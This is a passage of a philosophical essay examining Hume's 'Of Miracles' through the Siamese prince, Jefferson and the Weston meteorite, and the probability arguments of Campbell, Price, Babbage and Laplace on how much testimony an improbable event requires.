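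Still, our experience of death is broader than the king's experience of water. He had seen water only at the temperatures of Siam, while people have observed the dead in hot and cold countries for as long as there are records. It is therefore less likely, given our experience, that the dead revive under some undiscovered condition than it was, given the king's, that water hardens under one. This is a good reason to want more evidence for a resurrection than for ice. But the difference is one of degree, and it is hard to see how it could give Hume a sharp line between the extraordinary and the miraculous.

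### Whether the prince reasoned justly

Some critics think the case damages Hume's whole argument. Millican observes that the case seems to imply that people should never accept testimony for surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific advance impossible. A scientist usually learns of a new effect from someone else's report, and would have to reject the report because nobody had seen the effect before. Hume's early critics similarly complained that on his theory nobody could infer any novel fact.

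The 1998 article on the prince adds, however, that the defenders of miracles undermined their own case, because the arguments they used to weaken the authority of uniform experience were more sceptical than Hume's. The difficulty may be that if long experience of corpses gives us little reason to expect the next one to stay dead, a man's return to life is not very surprising, and so is weak evidence that God sent him.

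The textbook chapter *David Hume and Miracles* defends the prince by arguing that what he ought to have believed depends on what he knew. Solid water was unprecedented in his experience, but strangers who lied or made up astonishing things to impress him were not, and they may have been common at a royal court. He chose the possibility that his experience made more probable, as Hume's general maxim requires. His reasoning was sound even though his conclusion was false, just as someone can reasonably expect good weather in June and be wrong.

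This seems a fair defence of the prince, who in Hume's account refused to believe only "the first relations" of frost. It is less convincing for Locke's king, who said he was sure the ambassador was lying. Suppose that before the conversation the king put the odds against water ever turning hard at 10,000 to 1, and that the ambassador's report is 100 times more probable if the story is true than if it is false. He should then put the odds against the story at 100 to 1. He is right not to believe it, but it has become much more credible, and his certainty was unjustified.

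If a Russian merchant who has never met the ambassador then gives the king the same report, and it is equally good evidence, the odds become even. A third traveller, independent of the other two, would make them 100 to 1 in favour. Another member of the ambassador's staff would add much less, since the two men could have agreed on the story. The prince can therefore learn the truth, as long as he gives ice some chance at the start and keeps listening. Hume presumably expected this, since he says how strong the testimony would have to be to convince the prince.

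Until the other travellers arrive, though, the prince is mistaken without having reasoned badly. People who apply the maxim can only match their belief to the evidence they have. When a claim concerns conditions that none of them has observed, all their evidence comes from other conditions, and they can apply the maxim correctly and still reach a false answer. This is no reason to believe such claims, since most of the tall stories that reached Siam were presumably false. But a lack of precedent, which sceptics about AI catastrophe also cite, is weaker evidence when the conditions are new.

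### Stones from the sky

Educated Europeans and Americans were in something like the prince's position when they heard that stones fall from the sky. The Geophysical Institute's *Early UFO Skeptics* says that the learned men of the eighteenth century could not believe it, and that some European museums threw away genuine meteorites as relics of superstition. It gives Thomas Jefferson as an example of this attitude. After two Yale professors reported a fall of stones in Connecticut in 1807, Jefferson, then president of the United States, supposedly said that he found it easier to think them liars than to accept that stones fall from the sky.

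The remark is probably spurious. Monticello's *Who is the liar now?* traces it to an 1874 address by the son of one of the professors, who introduced it as something Jefferson "is reported to have said" in Hume's well-known language about miracles. Monticello could not find the language in question, but it is presumably Hume's general maxim, since the remark compares the chance of a lie with the chance of the event. J. G. Burke is more cautious in a passage from his book on meteorites, reproduced in Pauli's *More on Jefferson and Weston from Burke* (2005). He mentions a second-hand report that Jefferson called the Connecticut story a lie, and he treats the famous sentence as conjecture. NZ Skeptics' *Who believed stones fall from the sky?* (2007) calls the evidence that scientists long rejected meteorites "far from convincing", so disbelief may have been less widespread than the popular story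 suggests.

Jefferson's letters are better evidence of what he thought. Publications from France had convinced Andrew Ellicott that stones did fall from the sky and that they formed in the atmosphere. Jefferson replied to him in October 1805 that he neither believed nor disbelieved the testimony. He did not know that stones forming in the air would violate the laws of nature, so he would not call it impossible. But it was so unlike any operation of nature yet seen that it required "testimony proportionately strong". He treated the stones as Hume had treated ice, as something outside experience that did not contradict it.

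The Connecticut stones fell at Weston on 14 December 1807, after a fireball and three loud explosions. Weston Historical Society's *Weston Meteorite* describes how two Yale professors, Benjamin Silliman and James Kingsley, visited every place where people had reported a stone and interviewed many eyewitnesses. On 15 February 1808, Jefferson wrote to Daniel Salmon, who had a stone and proposed to show it to Congress. In the letter, printed in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, he suggests that a scientific society should examine it instead. He writes that people should not deny whatever they cannot explain, but that facts that bear no analogy to the laws of nature "as yet known to us" need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty". He adds that a cautious mind will weigh the phenomenon's conflict with everything observed before, the strength of the testimony, and the errors of the senses.

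Jefferson allows, with the words "as yet known to us", that the known laws may be incomplete, a possibility Millican finds missing in Hume. Jefferson also leaves the question open, hoping that people with the right qualifications will establish what happened. His letter comes close to the modern slogan, and a reader quotes it in a comment under Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, an article on the slogan's history.

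Strong proof already existed when he wrote. Thousands of stones had fallen around L'Aigle, in Normandy, in April 1803, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot questioned people of different occupations in separate villages and mapped where the stones lay. The stones resembled each other but not the local rock. A hoax would have required many villagers to agree on a story and someone to scatter the stones. *First Recorded Fall of Meteorites in the United States* (2020) treats the L'Aigle inquiry as the proof that such stones were fragments of meteoroids.

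Jefferson was better placed than the prince, because he could have looked for this evidence. In 1805 he had admitted that he had not seen the documents that convinced Ellicott. He also seems to have let doubts about a bad explanation count against the fall itself. In the letter to Salmon, he grants that it may be hard to explain how the stone came to be where it was, and asks whether it is easier to explain how it got into the clouds. He assumes here that the stone started on the ground or formed in the air. The New England Historical Society's *The Weston Meteorite of 1807 Brings Scientific Research to America* records that Silliman had already published a different answer on 29 December 1807, that the fireball had come from space. Jefferson was right to doubt that stones form in the atmosphere, but this had no bearing on whether one had landed in Weston. In March 1808 the American Philosophical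 Society, which he had recommended to Salmon, heard Silliman's report and accepted it for publication.

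## Does Hume's argument rule out every miracle in advance?

Jefferson would not call falling stones impossible, and he said what would persuade him. Readers of "Of Miracles" have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether Hume was similarly open to being persuaded of a miracle. On the strong reading, he argues that no testimony could ever establish one, and on the weak reading, he argues that testimony could but that none in history has been good enough. Only someone who accepts the strong claim can dismiss a report without knowing anything about the witnesses.

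### What Hume wrote

The clearest support for the strong reading is in Part I, where Hume says that uniform experience gives "a direct and full proof, from the very nature of the fact", against any miracle. In the story of Queen Elizabeth, he says that her death "neither was, nor possibly could be real". His only reply to the witnesses of the cures at the tomb in Paris is that what they reported was impossible. In the first edition, he denied that any report of a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability", let alone to a proof.

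Other passages support the weak reading. The general maxim states a condition under which Hume would believe a man who said he had seen the dead revive. Hume opens Part II by saying that he had been too generous to actual testimony, which would be pointless if no testimony could succeed. He accepts the eight days of darkness. Hume would also hardly have needed Part II, which is about twice as long as Part I, if Part I had already ruled out every miracle.

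The philosopher John Earman points out in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that Hume changed the statement of his conclusion in the 1768 edition, replacing "can ever possibly amount to" with "has ever amounted to". Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, had published a criticism of the essay the year before, and Hume had told him that his way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". Earman suspects a connection but calls the evidence unclear, since even the 1748 edition had a footnote making an exception for miracles that do not support a religion. Whatever his reason for the change, Hume probably noticed the difference between "can" and "has". But he left the passages about Elizabeth and the Paris tomb unchanged, so the revised essay still supports both readings.

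Earman thinks Hume kept a strong thesis about religion. In the same paragraph as the revised sentence, Hume writes that no human testimony can prove a miracle so as to make it the foundation of a religion. The Internet Infidels essay, which favours the weak reading, takes Hume to show only that doubting such miracles is reasonable, not that believing in them is unreasonable. This seems too mild, because Hume says that "all men of sense" will reject a religious version of the Elizabeth story without examining it, which suggests that he did think such belief unreasonable.

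### The charge of circularity

Hume says that nobody has observed a dead man come back to life in any age or country. But people in several ages and countries have said they did. Hume can call experience against resurrection uniform only if all these reports are false, which is the point in dispute. Many critics have concluded that he assumes what he set out to prove.

George Campbell, in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762), made a similar objection by distinguishing personal experience from experience derived from testimony. Personal experience is too narrow for Hume's purpose, since a peasant relying on it would have to reject any report unlike what he had seen himself. But if Hume relies on derived experience, he bases the authority of testimony on experience that itself depends on testimony, which Campbell calls a "circle in causes". Campbell is disputing Hume's premise that people trust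 testimony only because experience has shown it to be reliable.

In *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003), Robert Fogelin replies that Earman and earlier critics have misread the structure of the argument. On his account, Hume uses Part I to set a standard: because of what a miracle is, testimony for one has to be extremely good. In Part II, Hume argues that no testimony for a religious miracle has come close to meeting that standard. Fogelin defends Hume's premises and rejects the critics' account of what Hume concluded from them. A person can apply such a standard without assuming that any report is false.

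This is a good answer when there is only one report. A listener can observe that everyone else has stayed dead and then ask whether this witness is reliable enough to establish an exception. This is no more circular than counting the forgeries in a box of coins before testing the next coin.

Hume's argument works less well where there are many reports. A sceptic reasons in a circle if he rejects each report of a revival because experience is otherwise uniform, but considers experience uniform only because he has rejected all the other reports in the same way. He can avoid this by leaving the disputed reports undecided. With 1,000 reported revivals among 200 billion deaths, for example, only one death in 200 million would have ended in a revival even if every report were true. Hume could no longer call experience "uniform" or claim a "full proof", but a new report would still start with very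 long odds against it.

Campbell was also among the early critics who used Hume's example of the Indian prince against him. He said that nobody in the eighteenth century had experience of what would happen "at the command of one divinely commissioned". That argument faces the difficulty already described, that the reported miracle is often the only sign that the person was divinely commissioned.

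### Campbell's ferry

Campbell also disputes how much the strangeness of an event should weaken testimony for it. In a passage that Earman reprints, he imagines living near a ferry that has made a thousand safe round trips. A stranger tells him, seriously, that he has just seen the boat sink and the current carry off the passengers. Campbell says that anyone with common sense would treat this as probable evidence, though Hume's rule of subtraction seems to set two thousand safe crossings against a single report. He adds that if a second stranger came from the river and said the boat had landed safely, his word would count more against the story than fifty thousand earlier crossings.

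The ferry example is a fair objection to subtracting contrary evidence, but not to the general maxim. Boats sometimes sink, and strangers seldom invent drownings, so the story is more likely to be true than false. Campbell accepts Hume's point that an event's uncommonness is a presumption against it, but says this presumption can "very rarely, if ever" defeat ample testimony from good witnesses.

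Campbell also notes that Hume gave a similar example. Campbell thinks no conclusion from experience is stronger than the regular succession of day and night, because the instances are countless and have no exceptions. Yet Hume allows that testimony could establish eight days of darkness. Campbell presents this as an inconsistency, and on the strong reading it is one. On the weak reading, Hume and Campbell agree that testimony can overcome uniform experience, and they disagree about how often it has.

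### Whether a proof leaves room for doubt

Earman attacks the premise that uniform experience amounts to a proof. Hume defines proofs as arguments from experience that "leave no room for doubt or opposition". Earman takes this to mean that uniform experience gives a law a probability of 1 and any exception to it a probability of zero. No later evidence could then make an exception credible, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

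The objection also applies outside religion. Earman notes that physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and never confirmed that one decayed, but they still spend time and money looking for a decay. If uniform experience had reduced the chance of an exception to zero, their experiments would make no sense. Price had made much the same complaint against Hume. He wrote that if a solid object lands on the same face a million times, it is only probable that it will do so again. He drew on the work of his friend Thomas Bayes, from which it follows that after n successes and no failures the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a million throws that is 1,000,001 in 1,000,002, which leaves a small chance of an exception.

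Peter Millican replies that proofs in Hume's sense can differ in strength. Hume says that when one proof opposes another, the stronger must prevail. This could not happen if each proof carried a probability of 1, because an event and its absence cannot both be certain. Hume also told his friend Hugh Blair in 1761 that the proof against a miracle is "full and certain when taken alone", which allows for opposing evidence.

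Hume's definition of "proof" supports Earman's reading, but the way he uses the word supports Millican's. His use seems the better guide, since the argument of Part I requires proofs of unequal strength. "No room for doubt" may then describe how people ordinarily feel about lead and fire, rather than a probability of 1. Earman's objection still defeats anyone who gives miracles no chance at all, whether or not Hume did.

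### Babbage's six witnesses

If the chance of a miracle is small but not zero, it should be possible to work out how much testimony would outweigh its improbability. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, tried this in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837). The figures here come from the second edition of 1838. According to its preface on Darwin Online, he had nearly rewritten the chapter on Hume for that edition.

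Babbage, in *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, accepts Hume's general maxim, which he says "immediately commands our assent" once a reader understands its terms. He takes "miraculous" to mean very improbable. He objects only to Hume's further claim, as he reads the essay, that no number of witnesses could meet the maxim's condition, because people have sometimes known witnesses to be wrong but have never known nature to vary. Babbage thinks the only way to test this claim is to put numbers on the improbability of the miracle and the improbability that the witnesses are wrong.

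Babbage represents the miracle with an urn that holds only black and white balls. Someone has drawn a great many balls, putting each back, and all were black. The chance that the next ball is white represents the chance that the next dead man revives. By the rule that follows from Bayes, that chance is about 1 divided by the number of earlier draws, and Babbage puts the odds against a revival at 200 billion to 1.

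Babbage assumes independent witnesses who are each right 99 times in 100. Over 10,000 occasions, two such witnesses would on average both be right 9,801 times, disagree 198 times and both be wrong once. The chance that six would all be wrong is (1/100)^6, or one in a million million. This is five times as improbable as the miracle, so Babbage concludes that six witnesses are enough.

His figures are nearly right. Each witness is 99 times more likely to report a revival if it happened than if it did not (99 chances in 100 against 1 in 100). Six witnesses together give a likelihood ratio of 99 to the sixth power, or about 941,000 million. Dividing by 200,000 million gives odds of about 4.7 to 1 in favour of the revival, or a probability of roughly 82%. Babbage's "five times" is slightly high because he ignores the chance that one of the six would fail to report a real revival. With five witnesses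 the odds would be about 21 to 1 against, and with seven about 466 to 1 in favour.

In a long note, which Victorian Web reproduces, Babbage raises the number of deaths to a million million and tries several interpretations of the maxim. He calculates that 25 witnesses are enough if each tells one falsehood for every ten truths, and 13 if each tells one for every hundred. Making the miracle more likely than not would take only 13 and 7 witnesses, respectively. Babbage's larger numbers fit a stricter test, in which the chance that the testimony is false, after all the witnesses have spoken, must be smaller than the chance of the miracle was before any of them spoke. He finds that on every interpretation a finite number of witnesses is enough, provided that each is right more often than wrong.

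Earman shows that even this proviso is stronger than necessary. A witness needs only to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Someone who would report a real revival 80% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time is a terrible witness, but the reports of 91 such independent witnesses would outweigh odds of 200 billion to 1 against a revival. If Hume meant that no amount of testimony could be enough, this refutes him.

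### How six witnesses can be wrong together

The result depends on multiplying the six chances of error, which is valid only if one witness's mistake doesn't make the others' mistakes more likely. Babbage excludes collusion "by hypothesis" and ends his note by saying that his whole argument applies to independent witnesses. He adds that the likelihood of collusion depends on facts that nobody had yet collected well enough to treat mathematically.

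Suppose there is one chance in a million that a single source of error misled all six witnesses, perhaps because the man was never dead or one trickster fooled them all. If no revival took place, the chance that all six would report one is then about one in a million, because six separate mistakes are far less likely. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot be more than a million. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 200,000 million gives odds of at most 1 to 200,000 in favour of the revival. The testimony that made the miracle probable when the witnesses' errors were independent now leaves it very improbable.

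Adding more witnesses does not help if the same mistake could affect them too. Six thousand people who watched the same trick cannot raise the ratio above a million. For the revival to be more likely than not, the chance of a shared error would have to be less than about one in 200 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a group of people.

Hume's phrase "either deceive or be deceived" covers both ways a group of witnesses can give the same false report. Babbage's condition that the witnesses have not colluded rules out an agreed lie, but people who have never spoken to each other can still all be taken in by the same deception, like the honest historians in Hume's story of Elizabeth.

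Arif Ahmed extends this defence in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (*Mind*, 2015). The standard objection to Hume is that many reports of the same miracle, made without collusion, should persuade a reasonable listener even if a single report should not. Ahmed replies that such reports still lack the kind of independence that would undermine Hume's argument.

Reports from people who have never met can still fail to be independent, because independence here depends on what the listener can infer from each report. Suppose he hears a report of something very improbable and thinks it is probably false. He then has some reason to suspect that something is producing false reports of this kind, such as a rumour, an illusion or a common human weakness. A second false report would then be less surprising than the first, so the second report is weaker evidence that the event happened, which multiplying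 the chances ignores.

Earman's beliefs about alien abduction illustrate the problem. Many Americans say aliens have abducted them, and they draw similar pictures of their captors. Earman gives such visits some chance of being real, since many stars have planets and some of those planets may support intelligent life. Yet he says hundreds of millions of witnesses would not convince him, though a piece of a flying saucer would sway him. He blames the resemblance between the stories largely on television and the press, and he thinks an investigator would also have to consider whether humans are built to have such experiences.

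Ahmed thinks that nothing in principle prevents someone from arranging conditions that would make witnesses independent, whether they report aliens or religious miracles. His objection is strong against crowds who saw the same thing in the same place, but weaker where the witnesses differ in almost every way that could lead them astray, as in Hume's example of the eight days of darkness.

### The version that survives

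Hume's argument does not rule out every miracle in advance. To do so, it would have to assign miracles a probability of zero, so that no evidence could make one believable, or show that witnesses can never be independent enough to establish one. Hume does not justify either step, and his own example of the eight days of darkness counts against ruling out every miracle.

The version limited to religious miracles is harder to judge. Hume supports it with the many occasions on which religious people have been wrong about miracles, and Earman agrees that the record is bad. He says the collective hysteria at faith healings makes participants unable to report accurately. But he adds that the error rate depends on which witnesses one counts. Believers who think faith should not rest on miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, might make quite few mistakes. Religious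 enthusiasm is therefore a good reason to trust a witness less, but it does not justify a rule that no religious witness can be good enough.

The weak claim still holds. It includes the general maxim, which Earman calls a tautology. Hume was not the first to demand extraordinary proof, as Bayly and Sykes show. Earman adds the example of Peter Annet, a critic of the resurrection who asked for "more than common proof" of an extraordinary history shortly before Hume wrote. But the maxim is easy to misapply, for example by counting Babbage's witnesses without asking how they might all be wrong together.

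The other part is the claim that no recorded testimony has met the standard. Earman calls this claim substantial and important but complains that Hume barely argues for it. Hume gives short accounts of several miracles and leaves out the resurrection of Jesus, which English writers had been debating in detail for some twenty years. Earman shares Hume's low expectations of such reports, but he calls this a personal opinion that could be substantiated only by studying collective hysteria and particular cases. Hume disliked that sort of work. He told Blair that everyone he had known who looked carefully into nonsense had come to believe it "before the end of his inquiries". The remark is a sensible reason not to spend one's life on stories about witches, but a person who holds the weak claim cannot use the remark to decide whether a particular report is true.

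## Laplace's calculation and the lottery objection

Hume and Campbell agreed that an event's strangeness should weaken testimony for it, though they disagreed about how much. Richard Price denied that it should weaken testimony at all, arguing in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767) that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". If he was right, the maxim fails in every version, because a strange claim would need no better evidence than a familiar one.

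*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) calls the dissertation a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume and takes its basic point to be that many fallible but independent witnesses can outweigh a great improbability. Babbage later worked this out in detail. Price's lottery objection is a separate argument that needs only one witness.

### The newspaper and the lottery

Price begins with newspapers, which mostly print uncommon facts, such as that someone is alive in his hundredth year, that lightning has killed a man or that a woman has given birth to three children at once. If a paper that is right two times in three prints nine such stories, about six of them are true. But each event is much rarer than a false report, so Price thinks readers who followed Hume's general maxim would reject all nine.

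He then takes what he calls a higher case. The British lotteries of his day could have 50,000 tickets, and the organisers drew them one after another. The number of possible orders is 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 50,000, which has more than 200,000 digits. The odds beforehand against the order drawn were greater than the odds against any miracle that Hume's critics or defenders ever put a figure on. Yet "the most common testimony is sufficient to put us out of doubt about it", and people believe a list of lottery results without asking for several independent witnesses.

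Price concludes that people constantly and reasonably believe reports of events that are far less probable than a lie or a mistake. The observation about lotteries is correct, and anyone who accepts the maxim has to explain it. People believe the list even when they have money at stake, so the unimportance of lottery results doesn't explain it.

### Laplace's two urns

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the explanation in the chapter on testimony of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He does not name Price there, but he mentions "some authors" who made one of Price's arguments, that a witness deserves the same belief for an extraordinary fact as for an ordinary one because both look equally clear to the eye.

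Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. At first he assumes that the witness never makes an honest mistake, so that every false report is a lie. Someone draws one number from an urn that contains a thousand, and the witness announces number 79. This can happen in two ways:

- Number 79 came out, and the witness told the truth. The chance of this is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000.
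- Another number came out, the witness lied, and of the 999 wrong numbers he happened to choose 79. The chance of this is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1/10,000.

The first is nine times as probable as the second, so the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, up from 1/1000 before the witness spoke. The event is now as probable as the witness is reliable, as Price said it would be.

Laplace then changes the contents of the urn to 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and the same witness announces that it is white. The chance that the white ball came out and he told the truth is still 9/10,000. But if a black ball came out and he lied, he could only have said white. The chance of this is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999/10,000. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1,008, less than 1%. With a million balls, only one of them white, it would be about one in 111,000.

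If each drawing is repeated 10,000 times, the white ball comes out about ten times, and the witness correctly announces it nine times. A black ball comes out 9,990 times, and about 999 times he lies and says it was white. Only nine of his 1,008 announcements of a white ball are therefore true. When the balls are numbered, 79 also comes out about ten times, and he correctly announces it nine times. He again lies about 999 times when another ball is drawn, but those lies are spread over all the wrong numbers, so only about one of them is "79". Nine out of ten announcements of 79 are therefore true.

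Drawing the white ball and drawing number 79 are equally improbable before anyone speaks, and the witness is equally honest in both cases. The cases differ only in how likely he would be to make his particular statement if it were false. That probability is 1/10 × 1/999, or one in 9,990, for number 79 and one in ten for the white ball.

### What the calculation does to Price's objection

The likelihood ratio of a report depends on this figure. The witness is 8,991 times more likely to announce 79 if it was drawn than if it was not, but only nine times more likely to announce a white ball if one was drawn. The prior odds are 1 to 999 in both cases, so a report needs a ratio above 999 to make the event more likely than not, and only the report of 79 has one.

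An improbable event therefore always needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio, but a plain statement by a moderately honest man can sometimes supply it. We believe lottery results on ordinary testimony, and Price wrongly inferred from this that their improbability does not matter. Adding tickets makes each result less probable, but it also makes a liar or a careless printer less likely to name that particular result, and the two effects cancel each other.

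Hume's general maxim survives in the same way. Under the maxim, the listener compares the probability of the fact with the probability that the testimony is false. If the second probability is the witness's general tendency to lie, which is one in ten, Hume would have to reject the report of number 79. But the chance that the witness would announce 79 when another number had come out is one in 10,000, while the chance of drawing 79 is one in a thousand. On this reading, the falsehood of the report is more "miraculous" than the fact, so the listener should believe the report. Hume did not say which he meant, and his phrase "either deceive or be deceived" fits both, so Price's objection at least showed that the maxim needed to be stated more carefully.

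Price supposes that his newspaper's reports of uncommon facts have turned out true two times in three. If so, two in three of its uncommon stories are true, a point he calls so plain "as to be trifling". This record already allows for how rare the events are. If the paper were instead right two times in three about everything it printed, including the price of corn and the arrival of ships, a reader could not assume that it was right as often about people struck by lightning. Similarly, Laplace's witness is right nine times in ten overall but is nearly always wrong when he announces a white ball.

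### Where Price went wrong

Price considered a case with coloured balls and got the answer wrong. He imagines an honest witness whose senses mislead him one time in ten. The witness says that someone has drawn a black ball, in the dark, from a heap of a hundred balls. Price claims the odds are nine to one that the report is true, whether the heap contains 33 black balls, ten or only one. By Laplace's method, the probabilities are about 82%, 50% and 8%. When only one ball is black, the witness is much more likely to have mistaken one of the 99 white balls for it than to have seen it correctly.

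Price thought the proportion of true reports would stay the same because the eye is no more likely to fail with a rare colour than with a common one. Earman, who reprints the dissertation and uses Laplace's examples to assess it, agrees with Price about the lottery but finds that his claim is not true in general. An eye that fails equally often with every ball produces many false reports of the rare colour because nearly all the balls are the common colour.

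Another of Price's examples can be either kind of case, depending on what the witness was asked. A witness who is wrong as often as he is right says that a particular face of a die came up twice in two throws. The odds against this were 35 to 1, and Price says that the report makes it an even chance. This is correct if the witness was asked what the two throws were and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the 35 other results. But if he was asked only whether that face came up twice, and is equally likely to say yes whether or not it did, his yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds remain 35 to 1 against. The two versions differ only in the range of possible wrong answers.

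### Witnesses with something to gain

Price treats lies more carefully than mistakes. He admits that a story's improbability can be a reason to doubt the witness's honesty, because surprising stories attract attention, which tempts people to invent them. If someone says the first number drawn in a lottery was 1,500, we believe him immediately, but if he says it was 1, we hesitate, though the two are equally probable. Price also imagines a man who says he walked through Guildhall during the draw and heard his age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. Few people would believe him. But if he merely reported the three numbers and his listeners noticed the coincidence themselves, they would have no special reason to doubt him.

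Laplace calculates the effect of such a temptation. Suppose the witness has bet on number 79, or would gain in some other way if people thought it had come out. When he lies, he no longer picks a wrong number at random, and the chance that he picks 79 might be one in nine. The probability that 79 really came out then falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. He will also be more inclined to tell the truth if 79 does come out, but even if he were certain to do so, the probability would rise only to 10/121, a little over 8%.

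| What the witness announces | Chance of the result beforehand | Chance of this announcement if it is false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, with no reason to prefer it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,990 | 90% |
| Number 79, after betting on it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90 | 7.5% |
| The one white ball among 999 black | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |

Laplace applies the same reasoning to an argument of Pascal's, which the Scottish mathematician John Craig had put into mathematical form. Witnesses report God's promise that people who obey a certain rule will enjoy an infinity of happy lives. However weak the testimony, the argument goes, an infinite reward multiplied by any small chance is still infinite, so the rule is worth obeying. Laplace compares the witnesses to a man who announces that the highest number in an urn has been drawn and who has a strong interest in saying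 so. If he lies one time in ten, and names the highest number in half of his lies, the probability that his announcement is true is less than one in 51 with a thousand numbers, and less than one in 50,001 with a million. Likewise, the more happy lives the witnesses promise, the less credible the promise is. On these figures, the probability falls as fast as the number of lives rises, so a promise of any number is worth fewer than 20.

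This argument works only if a liar would be as ready to promise an enormous reward as a modest one, which is plausible because a bigger promise is no harder for him to make. The argument is also a reply to Locke's exception for miracles, which Laplace quotes in full as an example of how even good philosophers had misunderstood testimony. An impostor who claims a miracle has the same kind of interest as the witness who has bet on number 79.

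### Improbable and extraordinary

Before he discusses testimony, Laplace defines the word "extraordinary". People sort possible events into classes, and they call an event extraordinary if its class has very few members. A hundred heads in a row is no less probable than any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses. It seems extraordinary because people divide the sequences into regular ones, which are few, and irregular ones, which are far more numerous. Drawing the one white ball from a million is extraordinary because people sort the balls into only two classes, white and black. Drawing number 475,813 from a million numbers is ordinary because nobody has put that number in a class of its own.

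Laplace explains that a class matters when something besides chance, such as a person's intention, would favour its members, so what counts as "extraordinary" doesn't depend only on how people happen to group things. If we find letters on a table that spell "Constantinople", we think someone arranged them, even though chance could have produced that arrangement as easily as any other, because the word is in use and a person would have a reason to spell it. If the word belonged to no language, we would suspect nothing.

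For the same reason, an ordinary event can become extraordinary when it is reported differently. A newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets is like the witness who names number 79. A stranger who says he won the lottery is more like the witness who announces a white ball, because tickets either win or lose and anyone who wanted to impress people would tell the same lie. If one in every thousand people without the winning ticket told it, there would be about a thousand false claims for each true one. Both reports may describe the same event, since the stranger may hold the ticket whose number the paper printed, but the listener should believe the newspaper and ask to see the stranger's ticket.

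Two reports of ordinary events can together imply an extraordinary one. Laplace considers a witness who saw a man dead fifteen days ago and another who saw him alive yesterday. Neither report is improbable by itself, so some writers had argued that combining them should not make either less credible. Evidence for a resurrection usually consists of such a pair of reports, since few people claim to have watched the moment of revival.

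Laplace answers with an example of two urns, one containing a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness says that the first ball was white, and another says the same of the second. Each tells the truth nine times in ten. If both are right, a white ball was put in among a million black ones and then drawn out again. Given both reports, the probability that this happened is 81/18,000,082, or about one in 222,000. It is much more likely that one of the witnesses was wrong. If the second draw had been independent of the first, from a fresh pair of urns, the probability that both witnesses were right would have been 81%.

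The same method shows that agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when they agree on a detail that liars would be unlikely to choose independently. Two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. If they have not conspired, the probability that they are right is 2,079/2,080, because two liars would seldom name the same wrong number. If the urn contains only the numbers 1 and 2, the probability is 21/22, because two liars would have to name the same wrong number.

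### Is a miracle like a number or a white ball?

Price wanted his result to cover miracles. He argued that we can judge by eye the height of a man eight feet tall as well as that of a man five or six feet tall, and can see a withered limb restored as clearly as we can see one cut off. He wrote that if the Apostles were as sincere about the resurrection as about the crucifixion, we would have to believe both.

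Earman thinks the answer depends on the details of the case. His example is a man who walks across a lake. If nobody walked across, a witness was usually looking at an empty lake, and the case resembles the urn with one white ball. But other things might have happened instead, such as a man crossing while hanging from a balloon by invisible wires. The more these possibilities differ in what a witness would see, the closer the case comes to the lottery.

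It seems to me that the white ball is usually a better comparison for a miracle report than the lottery. A lottery result is easy to believe because its improbability comes entirely from its detail. It is one of many equally likely results, one of which had to happen. A witness who reports a miracle also gives details, perhaps that the man had been dead four days and that his name was Lazarus, and these lower the chance of that particular false report as well as the chance of the event. Once these effects cancel out, the listener still has to compare the chance that anyone rises from the dead with the chance that people tell such a story falsely, because nobody had to rise in the way that some lottery result had to occur.

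This does not settle the question against miracles, because Laplace's witness, who lies about the colour of a ball one time in ten, is unrealistically bad. If he called a black ball white only once in 100,000 times, his report of the white ball would be about 99% likely to be true. Earman likewise concludes that a sufficiently reliable witness could make any story credible, however improbable, although for any given witness who may lie or err, some stories are too improbable to believe on his word.

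### Three statements by Laplace

After defining "extraordinary", Laplace concludes that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs strong proofs, and this sentence gives him a place in the history of the slogan. His reason, which is close to Hume's, is that witnesses may deceive or be deceived, and these explanations become more probable as the event becomes less probable. O'Toole (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found the French original in a yearbook published in 1811 as well as in the 1814 *Essay*, and O'Toole's later chronology dates it to 1810. Laplace's word for the event is *fait* ("fact"), and he asks for "strong" proofs without suggesting that they must be of an unusual kind.

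Laplace's chapter on testimony contains a harsher remark: "There are things so extraordinary that nothing can balance their improbability." A comment under Skepticblog's article on the slogan points out that this is a different claim, because it means that even extraordinary evidence is sometimes not enough. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Laplace says that we would not believe a man who told us that a hundred dice had all landed on the same face. If we saw it ourselves, we would accept it after checking the circumstances carefully and asking other people whether they saw it too. The odds against it are about 10⁷⁷ to 1, so by this reasoning sufficient evidence could establish almost anything.

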